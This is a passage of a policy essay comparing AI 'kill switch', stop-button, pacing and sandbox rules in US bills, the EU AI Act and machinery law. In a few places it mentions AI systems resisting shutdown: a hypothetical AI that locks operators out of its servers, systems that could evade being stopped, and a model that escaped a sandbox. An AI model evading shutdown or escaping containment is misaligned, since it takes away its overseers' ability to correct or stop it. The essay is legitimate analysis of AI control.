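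The definition of loss of control is so broad that it also leaves unsettled when the Secretary could use the power. A cautious Secretary might use it only in a disaster. One with a grudge against a company could probably find some unintended goal in its products, and the company would have to obey first and appeal afterwards. SB 1047 avoided this danger by leaving the decision to the developer, but developers are biased against shutting down because a shutdown costs them money.

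Another objection is that the switch may not work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is "no actual red button" for AI. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many computers, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. The piece treats such stories as science fiction, but they identify a real weakness in both bills, because a legal duty to have a shutdown capability is worth little if the capability fails when the system resists.

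Regular testing would reduce this problem but not remove it. SB 1047 provided for annual audits, and Newsom's order asked for ongoing verification. H.R. 9917 would give the Secretary powers to investigate, but it does not schedule routine tests of the shutdown capability. It requires verification only after a company has reported carrying out an order, which is late to discover a fault. A physical emergency stop can also have a fault that goes unnoticed until someone uses it, so careful thought about the metaphor might have led drafters to require routine tests.

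### What the two bills leave out

| Possible gap | SB 1047, final version | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | No shutdown duty for copies outside the developer's control, except through operators of very large clusters | Only copies that a covered company operates |
| Models used only inside a firm | Included | Excluded until the firm offers the model to third parties |
| Training | Included | Not among the required capabilities |
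| Dependent services | The developer weighs disruption to critical infrastructure | The Secretary weighs such disruption and considers backups, and the company warns users after an order |

Neither bill could recall weights that are already on other people's computers. To address the danger before release, SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. H.R. 9917 has no such rule. It does require the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies make weights available. That might bring more companies under the bill, but it would not make a downloaded model any easier to shut down.

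The gaps for internal use and training probably matter more than they did in 2024, because some of the incidents that alarmed legislators happened before release. OpenAI's July incident, for example, began in an internal test. SB 1047 required a shutdown capability before training started and made no exception for testing in its definition of a safety incident. SB 53 kept a little of this. According to the California Legislature's digest, it deals with assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, although an assessment does not shut down a model.

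The design of H.R. 9917 is a more likely cause of these gaps than the kill switch metaphor. The bill defines a covered company by what it sells to others, which leaves out models in training and models for internal use. People do imagine a kill switch on a finished machine that is already running, and the bill with "kill switch" in its title is the one that overlooks training. But Newsom's officials also started from a kill switch, and they recommended independent testing through training and development as well as deployment.

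Businesses that depend on a model have a different worry, since for them a successful shutdown is itself the accident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the question of business continuity within days of the bill's introduction. An interview in TechTarget describes the opposite fear, of customers who want to stop a misbehaving system but can't pull the plug because it runs on somebody else's computers. H.R. 9917 gives these customers no switch of their own. (The EU AI Act's stop button, by contrast, is for the people who oversee a system in use.)

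H.R. 9917 does more than SB 1047 for customers when the government orders a shutdown, since it mentions backups and earlier versions and requires a warning. But the warning comes after the order, and the company has to give it only "to the extent practicable". For example, a clinic may use scheduling software from a small vendor that rents the underlying model from a covered company. The company knows the vendor but may not know about the clinic, which could first learn of the order when its scheduling software stops working.

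## Stop buttons in European law and technical standards

Europe's first Machinery Directive, from 1989, required emergency stops on machines decades before the EU regulated AI. The EU AI Act now asks for a "stop" button on high-risk AI systems, and one account holds that its drafters took the idea from this older safety law. They may instead have taken it from a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament recommended kill switches for robots. The two sources describe rather different devices, so the details of the AI Act's clause offer some evidence about which one its drafters followed.

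### Kill switches in the 2017 robotics resolution

The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Civil law rules on robotics* in February 2017 by more than three votes to one (European Parliament, 2017). The resolution is mostly about liability. It asked the European Commission to propose a directive and to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and even a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots.

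A "Licence for Designers" near the end of the annex says that engineers should "integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" so far as reasonable design objectives allow. It does not specify who should be able to use the switch or what the switch should stop, and the accompanying code of conduct is voluntary.

The phrase "kill switch" was much more prominent in the press. When members of the Parliament approved the text at an earlier stage in January, *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) reported a call for "urgent EU rules such as 'kill switches'", which sounds like a binding requirement. EUbusiness more accurately described the proposal as a voluntary code that would recommend kill switches for turning robots off in emergencies.

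The request for new legislation got a cautious reply. According to The Parliament Magazine, the reply was that EU laws already applied to robots, with the Machinery Directive listed first. This slightly supports the template account, since it shows which law came to mind first when someone in Brussels had to explain how the EU regulated robots.

### From "kill switches" to a "stop" button

The AI Act's wording on stopping a system, which does not include the term "kill switch", can be traced fairly clearly to two earlier documents. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines with a checklist that included the question of whether developers had provided a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI then listed the ability to intervene in real time and deactivate a system, with the example of a stop button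 or procedure in a driverless car.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 14 of the proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), required that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The pairing of a button with a procedure had appeared almost unchanged in three documents, so its immediate source was the Commission's own work on AI ethics. The White Paper's mention of a driverless car suggests that its drafters were picturing a machine, but doesn't show whether they had machinery law in mind.

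In June 2023, the Parliament proposed that the stop button should halt the system "in a safe state", and also proposed an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm performance. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) shows these changes alongside the other institutions' versions. The negotiators kept the safe state requirement and dropped the exception.

In its final wording, the European Commission's *Article 14* lists the stop button as the last of five abilities that overseers must have. The other four are the abilities to understand the system, resist relying on it too much, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which softens the stop button requirement. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, could argue that an employer who can ignore the ranking has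 little need for a button.

The Parliament also added a less noticed provision for stopping a system. The 2021 proposal required providers to correct, withdraw or recall a system that broke the rules. These are standard duties in product law, suited to goods that a shop can take off its shelves. The European Union's published table of the 2023 amendments shows that the Parliament inserted "to disable it", which suits software that the provider can still reach over the internet. The final Act kept the addition, which no politician seems to have called a kill switch. It is the closest the AI Act comes to the developer's shutdown in SB 1047, though the duty applies whenever a system fails to comply with the Act, not only in an emergency.

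### Three devices compared

A third European rule, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, requires algorithmic trading firms to have what it calls a "kill functionality". These firms let computers decide when to send orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues, sometimes thousands in a second. The Commission adopted the regulation in July 2016, seven months before the robotics resolution.

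| Device | What it must do | Who operates it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop on a machine | Stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks | Whoever is close enough to reach the control | The manufacturer before sale, and users, who must be able to test safety functions where applicable |
| "Stop" button or similar procedure on a high-risk AI system | Bring the system to a halt in a safe state | A person whom the deployer has assigned to oversee the system | Usually the provider before release, and public authorities afterwards |
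| Kill functionality at a trading firm | Cancel immediately any or all unexecuted orders at any or all venues | The firm, whose compliance staff need access to it or constant contact with someone who has access | The firm in a yearly self-assessment, which its regulator can ask to see |

The trading rule puts a control metaphor in the operative text of a binding law and defines it there. The defined function has little in common with a switch, since it does not require the firm to turn its algorithm off and cannot undo completed trades. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. The word "kill" does not suggest this requirement, but a firm that could not trace its orders might have to cancel all of them because of one faulty algorithm.

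Trading venues also need their own kill functionality, for instance to cancel the orders of a member whose systems have failed so badly that it can't do so itself. It is sensible for venues to have this function as well as firms. "Kill switch" was already a technical term in finance, so the Commission may have picked up the word along with the practice. Either way, the lawyers who wrote the definition specified what a trading firm needed and took almost none of it from the image of a switch.

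### What Article 14 has in common with machinery law

The drafters of the AI Act had machinery law close at hand, though this does not prove that they copied from it. The Commission published proposals for both laws on 21 April 2021, and their file numbers are consecutive. EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206 EU* (2021) gives the AI Act's number as 2021/0106, and the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gives the machinery file's number as 2021/0105.

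The phrase "safe state" is better evidence. It is a standard term in safety engineering for a condition in which a machine poses no unacceptable danger. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the current directive in January 2027, a remote supervisor must be able to stop a driverless vehicle or other driverless mobile machine, or move it to "a safe position and a safe state". Someone thinking only of a kill switch would have had no particular reason to add the phrase, because that image is about ending something, not the condition it is left in.

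The exception that the Parliament proposed in 2023 also has a counterpart in the Machinery Regulation, under which a machine needs no emergency stop if the device would not reduce the risk. The Parliament's drafters may have known this rule or simply seen the same problem.

But most of the machinery rules on stopping are missing from Article 14:

- An emergency stop must work at all times, whatever mode the machine is in.
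- Once someone has pressed it, the machine must stay stopped until someone resets the device, and the reset must not restart the machine by itself.
- Where machines work together, the control must also stop connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.
- Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after someone has given the command.
- The emergency stop is a backup to other protective measures and must not replace them.

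A drafter who had copied the emergency-stop clause would probably have kept at least one of these details. Article 9 of the AI Act, by comparison, repeats medical device law's wording on risk management almost verbatim. Article 14 looks more like a general product safety idea with one engineering term added. The omissions may have been deliberate, because Article 14 has to cover exam-marking software and border control systems as well as robots.

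The template account therefore explains the clause better than the kill switch metaphor does, though less well than one might expect. It accounts for "safe state" and the duties to withdraw and recall. The kill switch metaphor predates the clause, but any detail it might explain could also have come from machinery law. Both include a physical button, which the Act makes optional by allowing a "similar procedure".

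### The technical standards

Machinery law leaves much of the detail to ISO 13850, an international standard on emergency stops. In Europe it is a harmonised standard, so a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a page from a maker of industrial switches, describes the emergency stop as a "complementary" protective measure that works by intended human action. A document on the European Commission's website shows the red push button on a yellow background. Because cutting the power can be dangerous, ISO 13850 allows two kinds of stop. One removes power at once, while the other keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt.

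No AI standard is nearly as specific. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, says that organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and should assign responsibility for using them. These verbs cover more than a stop button does. A bank could supersede a faulty fraud detector by switching to an older version, disengage it by sending its decisions to staff, or deactivate it. NIST's companion playbook also suggests planning for backup systems. The framework is voluntary, sets no time limit and requires no outside test.

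ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, deals with the controllability of automated AI systems. ISO calls a system controllable if a human or another external agent can "intervene" in its functioning. That other agent could be software, whereas Article 14 requires natural persons. The document covers how an observer can tell what state a system is in, how control passes from the system to another agent, what time and resources the transfer takes, and how to test all this. A person taking over a moving car needs several seconds to understand the traffic, so an immediate handover could cause the crash it was meant to prevent. TS 8200 is a technical specification, which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. Following it gives a firm no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

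European standards could create a presumption of conformity, but the standard on human oversight isn't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written a guideline on Article 14 in the meantime, but such guidance doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

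The binding texts are the Machinery Regulation, the trading rule and, once it applies, Article 14. None of them covers how to stop an AI system in as much detail as the non-binding texts do.

### How well the template fits AI

An emergency stop works well when the danger is in one place, the person who sees it can reach the control, and the machine is harmless once it stops. A factory robot usually meets all three conditions, but many high-risk AI systems do not.

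If 200 employers use the same program to screen job applicants, Article 14 gives each of them a way to stop its own use. When one employer stops because it finds that the program discriminates, the other 199 carry on until they hear about the fault. This isn't entirely a failure of the template, because a stop button on one drill doesn't stop other drills of the same model either. Product law deals with faulty designs through withdrawal and recall duties, which the AI Act also includes. These are slower than a stop button, though, and come too late if the program has already rejected thousands of people.

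The safe state is also harder to define. If a hospital stops the system that decides which emergency patients need a doctor first, the patients keep arriving. Stopping the system is safe only if staff can take over the work, and staff who haven't sorted patients by hand for years may do it badly. Article 14 does not require the hospital to keep an alternative ready. Article 15, on the robustness of AI systems, mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" only as something a provider's technical solutions may include.

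Machines have this problem too, so machinery law allows safeguard movements during an emergency stop and lets some circuits stay on to hold parts in place. Article 14 might have been better if its drafters had copied more of machinery law. The rule about connected equipment would be useful for AI agents, which can start programs on other computers that keep running after the agent has stopped. The rule that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping would address the fear, raised in the debate over H.R. 9917, that an advanced system might resist being turned off. Providers would find that rule much harder to meet for a system that can look for ways around it than for a saw, but they would at least have had to consider whether their system could prevent a stop.

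Because of its place in the Act, Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and only "during the period in which they are in use", so it doesn't cover training or internal tests. It also doesn't cover general-purpose models as such. For these, the Act instead lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power to take a product off the market again looks more like product law than like a kill switch.

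### When the duty starts

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it and other high-risk duties to December 2027 for standalone systems, such as recruitment software, and to August 2028 for AI inside other products. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time.

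The delay matters more than the dates suggest, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when its rules start to apply. If a provider lawfully sells a recruitment program for the first time in November 2027, Article 14 will apply to the program only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model, so the provider could keep selling the program to new customers without a stop button. Many of these exemptions may not last long, because software changes more often than machinery, but a provider would have a reason to describe its updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

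Under the amendments, machinery law will borrow from the AI Act rather than the other way round. Article 14 will no longer apply directly to a self-driving forklift. The Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The forklift will already need an emergency stop under the older rules. The Commission could decide that this device is enough, or it could add a separate duty to let someone interrupt the AI. EUROGIP (2026), a French organisation that follows workplace safety rules in Europe, notes that the effect depends on the content of the new rules. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act, though the one on human oversight is still a draft.

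## Brakes: pauses, slowdowns and moratoria

A stop button only halts a machine, while a brake lets a driver slow down and keep going. The driver decides how hard to press and when to let go, and needs a rough idea of the vehicle's speed to do either well. A law modelled on a brake would therefore need a measure of how fast AI is developing and a condition for relaxing its restrictions.

People who want such laws mostly write of pauses, moratoria, pacing and speed limits. These names cover three legal forms. A pause forbids some kind of development until a date or an event. A limit on pace or scale lets development continue but caps how fast it goes or how large it gets. An automatic halt takes effect when a measurement crosses a threshold, so nobody has to make the decision in the middle of an emergency. (Throttling under H.R. 9917 is something else, since it would slow a system already in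 use.)

Stock markets call an automatic halt a "circuit breaker". American exchanges adopted them after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, falls of 7 and 13 per cent in the S&P 500 share index each normally stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. This works because everybody can see the index and nobody disputes it. China's exchanges tried thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent in January 2016. The breaker ended trading early on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it, partly because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the halt. An AI developer who saw a threshold coming might also rush to act before a halt.

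### The 2023 letter

The best-known call for a pause in AI is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. According to a later press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The pause would have applied to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but the letter gave no way to tell in advance whether a system would exceed that threshold. The leading laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

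Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of that period could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The letter did propose using the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. But those protocols would have been for models nobody had yet seen, so his objection has some force.

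Amodei now believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said in January, according to the same press release, that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. If everyone attaches that condition, nobody pauses first, which is probably the best argument for a legal brake over a voluntary one.

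### Two bills from Bernie Sanders

In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed limiting the scale of AI. Their draft Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates to protect the public from AI. The clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* would require the later law to end the moratorium "expressly", so a safety law that didn't mention the moratorium would leave it in force. Construction sites are easy to find and count, but companies could keep training better models in their existing data centres.

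The second bill deals directly with AI development, combining a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on "advanced" AI. Only the pause resembles a brake. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and unveiled it on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

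The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second definition is much wider than the usual one, an intellect far beyond any human's. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet it, and the bill's new cabinet-level agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

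The pause would last until a federal regulator is operating and has set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary gives no deadline for this and no measure of "advanced". The length of the pause would therefore depend on how quickly officials worked, and hardly at all on how quickly AI became safer. A president could prolong the pause for years by leaving the agency unstaffed, or end it within months by publishing minimal rules. The agency is also supposed to enforce the prohibitions, but it could do little enforcement during the pause, which would end roughly when the agency starts work.

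People who violate or try to circumvent the bill's pauses and prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties therefore draw on weapons law rather than the image of a brake.

Common Dreams contrasts the bill with the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two other members of the House introduced on the day Sanders and Casar announced theirs. That act would have the standards agency NIST publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents. The Sanders and Casar bill, the stronger of the two, has some public support, since half of American adults say development should be paused, according to a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite. That result doesn't show how many would accept a pause without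 an end date.

### Asking a court for a halt

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under existing California laws. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Writers use different words for the same legal request. That headline uses "freeze", Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) uses "stop", and Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) uses "halt".

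The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices, and also alleges a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- building AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence in general
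- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that hacks other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developers may be unable to contain

Only the hacking looks clearly illegal under older law. For the rest, the plaintiffs rely heavily on executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". The warnings are evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but not that development breaks the law. A judge who agreed with the plaintiffs would still have to decide what counts as a new model and what the companies must do before they can resume. No court had ruled by the day after the filing.

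Litigation may already have slowed one company. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, according to a company spokesperson in a Reuters report quoted by Bot Mutiny. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the pause.

Another lawsuit makes the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development. Competition law generally treats agreements between rivals to hold back as a threat to customers, and Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

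### Pacing and speed limits

By November, Amodei was using the language of driving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. But he writes that developers must slow down as well as steer on "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". One of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

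Anthropic's voluntary slowdown is a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve later ones. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

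A compulsory wait is an unusual speed limit because it restricts how often a company can take a step, but not how large the step is. Its advantage is that an inspector only has to check dates. If each round of improvement takes 120 days and nothing else advances during the wait, a 14-day wait extends each round to 134 days and cuts the number of rounds per year by about 10 per cent. A 90-day wait cuts it by 43 per cent. If AI shortened the rounds to 20 days, even the 14-day wait would cut their number by 41 per cent. The rule therefore restrains development most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei most wants it to. However, engineers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the assumption that nothing else advances is weak.

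Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more to who sets the pace than to the pace itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the first essay, so Karpf sees little reason to let the industry regulate itself. Amodei answers that embedded outside evaluators would check compliance and that governments should make the rules binding on everyone. That would meet much of the objection if it happened, but for now the company chooses the number of days.

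### What the speedometer should measure

Legislators have so far measured frontier AI mainly by the computation used in training, as in SB 1047 and the EU AI Act. This measure appeals to them because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an auditor can check it against the chips and electricity used.

Training compute works less well as a measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, which would have put them below SB 1047's main threshold. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. Compute is closer to fuel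 burned than to speed, and the engines keep getting more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model trained just under a fixed cap three years from now would match one that needs eight times the cap today.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a dangerous model might soon fit on a computing cluster too small to monitor. This would be a problem for international agreements, many of which would rely on monitoring large clusters. A reply points out that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more compute. The finding may therefore apply to fewer models, but a threshold that misses frontier models is still inadequate.

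OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different quantity, pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

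A model's loss falls with better algorithms as well as bigger computers, so it can reveal changes that measuring compute alone would miss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample from the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

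Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Of these proposals, this one most resembles a stock market circuit breaker, although trading resumes after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has fixed the problem.

Kaplan welcomes the proposal but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A cap on loss would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the pause to find better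 training methods, and development would then be faster after the pause than before it.

Developers could also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) remark that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it is. They consider a perplexity limit good but worse than other ways of pacing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluation organisation METR who is unsure that perplexity is the right metric but prefers it to compute alone.

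Other proposals would measure what a company does instead of what its models can do. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose tracking the share of computing time that goes to capabilities research, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent in their illustration of pacing. They admit that simple disclosure would be too easy to cheat, and estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the proportion of AI research that AI itself performs and the quality of human oversight. All these measurements require access to a company's internal records, so whoever grants that access has some control over the results.

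| Proposal | Yardstick | Who would take the reading | What releases the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | "More powerful" than GPT-4, with no test | The laboratories themselves | At least six months |
| Data centre bill | Construction projects | Anyone who can see the site | A later law that expressly ends the moratorium |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | "Advanced" AI, not defined in the summary | Unclear until the new agency exists | A working regulator with rules |
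| Nonprofits' lawsuit | New models | A judge, with evidence from both sides | The court |
| Amodei's waiting period | Days | The company and its embedded evaluators | 14 days now, 60 to 90 under the proposed law |
| Pachocki's limits | Perplexity and other measurements | Each laboratory | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |

### Brake and accelerator in China

Chinese officials tend to present the brake as a reason to go faster. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control. Mark Beall made the same argument for H.R. 9917. The argument appeals to governments that want both safety and growth, and it does not commit them to a particular speed.

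The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee and the national cyber emergency centre released in September 2025, classifies risks and recommends technical and organisational precautions for them. One of its principles is preventing loss of control. But the framework is guidance, with no penalties of its own, and it doesn't cap the pace of development or the size of models. China's binding rules on generative AI do require security assessments for many services offered to the public, which can delay a release without slowing the research behind it.

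A State Council plan from August 2025 sets a numerical target for acceleration, more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but officials have no comparable figure for when to brake. Ding's remark came before both documents, but so did years of Chinese work on AI security, so the order of events is weak evidence that the image had any influence.

### When regulation is the brake

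Opponents of regulation also use the brake image, but they treat braking as harmful. They picture AI as a vehicle heading somewhere good, call rules a "brake on innovation", and conclude that legislators should not brake. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1.

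Supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most, that AI services cross state lines, and that delay would help China. These are reasonable arguments for uniform federal rules, but weaker ones for having no state rules while Congress has yet to write federal ones, which the 2025 clause could have meant for a decade. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fought the clause for that reason. He wants any federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with it.

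Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but would let Congress override the states on more ordinary matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. That division makes some sense, though a parent might reasonably ask why states should be barred from improving child safety. The brake metaphor doesn't help decide which level of government should regulate what, and the 2025 moratorium made no such division. It would have covered chatbots for children and hiring software along with the most powerful models, and the only condition for letting states resume regulation was that ten years had passed.

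## Sandboxes: testing under relaxed rules

Unlike "guardrail" or "leash", "sandbox" is a legal term, defined in the EU AI Act, which requires every member state to have an "AI regulatory sandbox". Somebody who knows the word from computing could easily misread that requirement, because regulators changed the word's meaning when they adopted it.

### From children's play to financial regulation

Programmers borrowed the word "sandbox" from children's play in the early 1990s. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Robert Wahbe and colleagues used "sandboxing" for a technique that stops untrusted code from writing to memory outside its own area. The programming language Java made the idea widely known a few years later. Web browsers ran small Java programs from websites but did not normally let them read or change the user's files.

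The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) brought the word "sandbox" into regulation in November 2015. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the FCA's scheme works. To join, a start-up with, say, a new payment app must offer a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers, and it must need the FCA's help. The FCA gives each successful applicant a case officer and a restricted authorisation to test its product on a limited number of real customers. After six months the firm submits a final report and leaves, often applying for permanent authorisation. The FCA admitted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019.

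A software sandbox protects everyone outside it from the program, but in the FCA's scheme the customers are inside with the product, and the firm gets some relief from the normal requirements. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) quotes the British energy regulator Ofgem, which defines a sandbox as a real-world trial "without some of the usual rules applying". A regulator can still confine the product by limiting the number of customers or the length of the test. But a technical sandbox fails if a program gets out, as happened at OpenAI in 2026, whereas a regulatory sandbox is meant to prepare products for the open market.

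Other governments quickly copied the FCA. By 2021 there were 73 regulatory sandboxes in 57 countries, according to Hellmann and colleagues. The European Parliament had called for sandboxes in resolutions since 2019, and the European Commission included them in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). The metaphor was therefore in use before the legal duty existed. But it came with a working scheme that drafters could copy, including the application, the supervised test and the final report, so the dates don't show how much of the influence came from the word and how much from the scheme.

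### What the AI Act requires

The Act defines a sandbox as a controlled framework in which a public authority lets a provider develop, train and test an innovative AI system for a limited time, under supervision and according to an agreed plan. The definition does not mention relaxing any rules.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires each member state to have at least one national sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. It postponed the deadline from 2 August 2026 and entered into force only six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Member states may share a sandbox or join an existing one that gives them equivalent coverage. The Commission's AI Office may also run one at EU level, mainly for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

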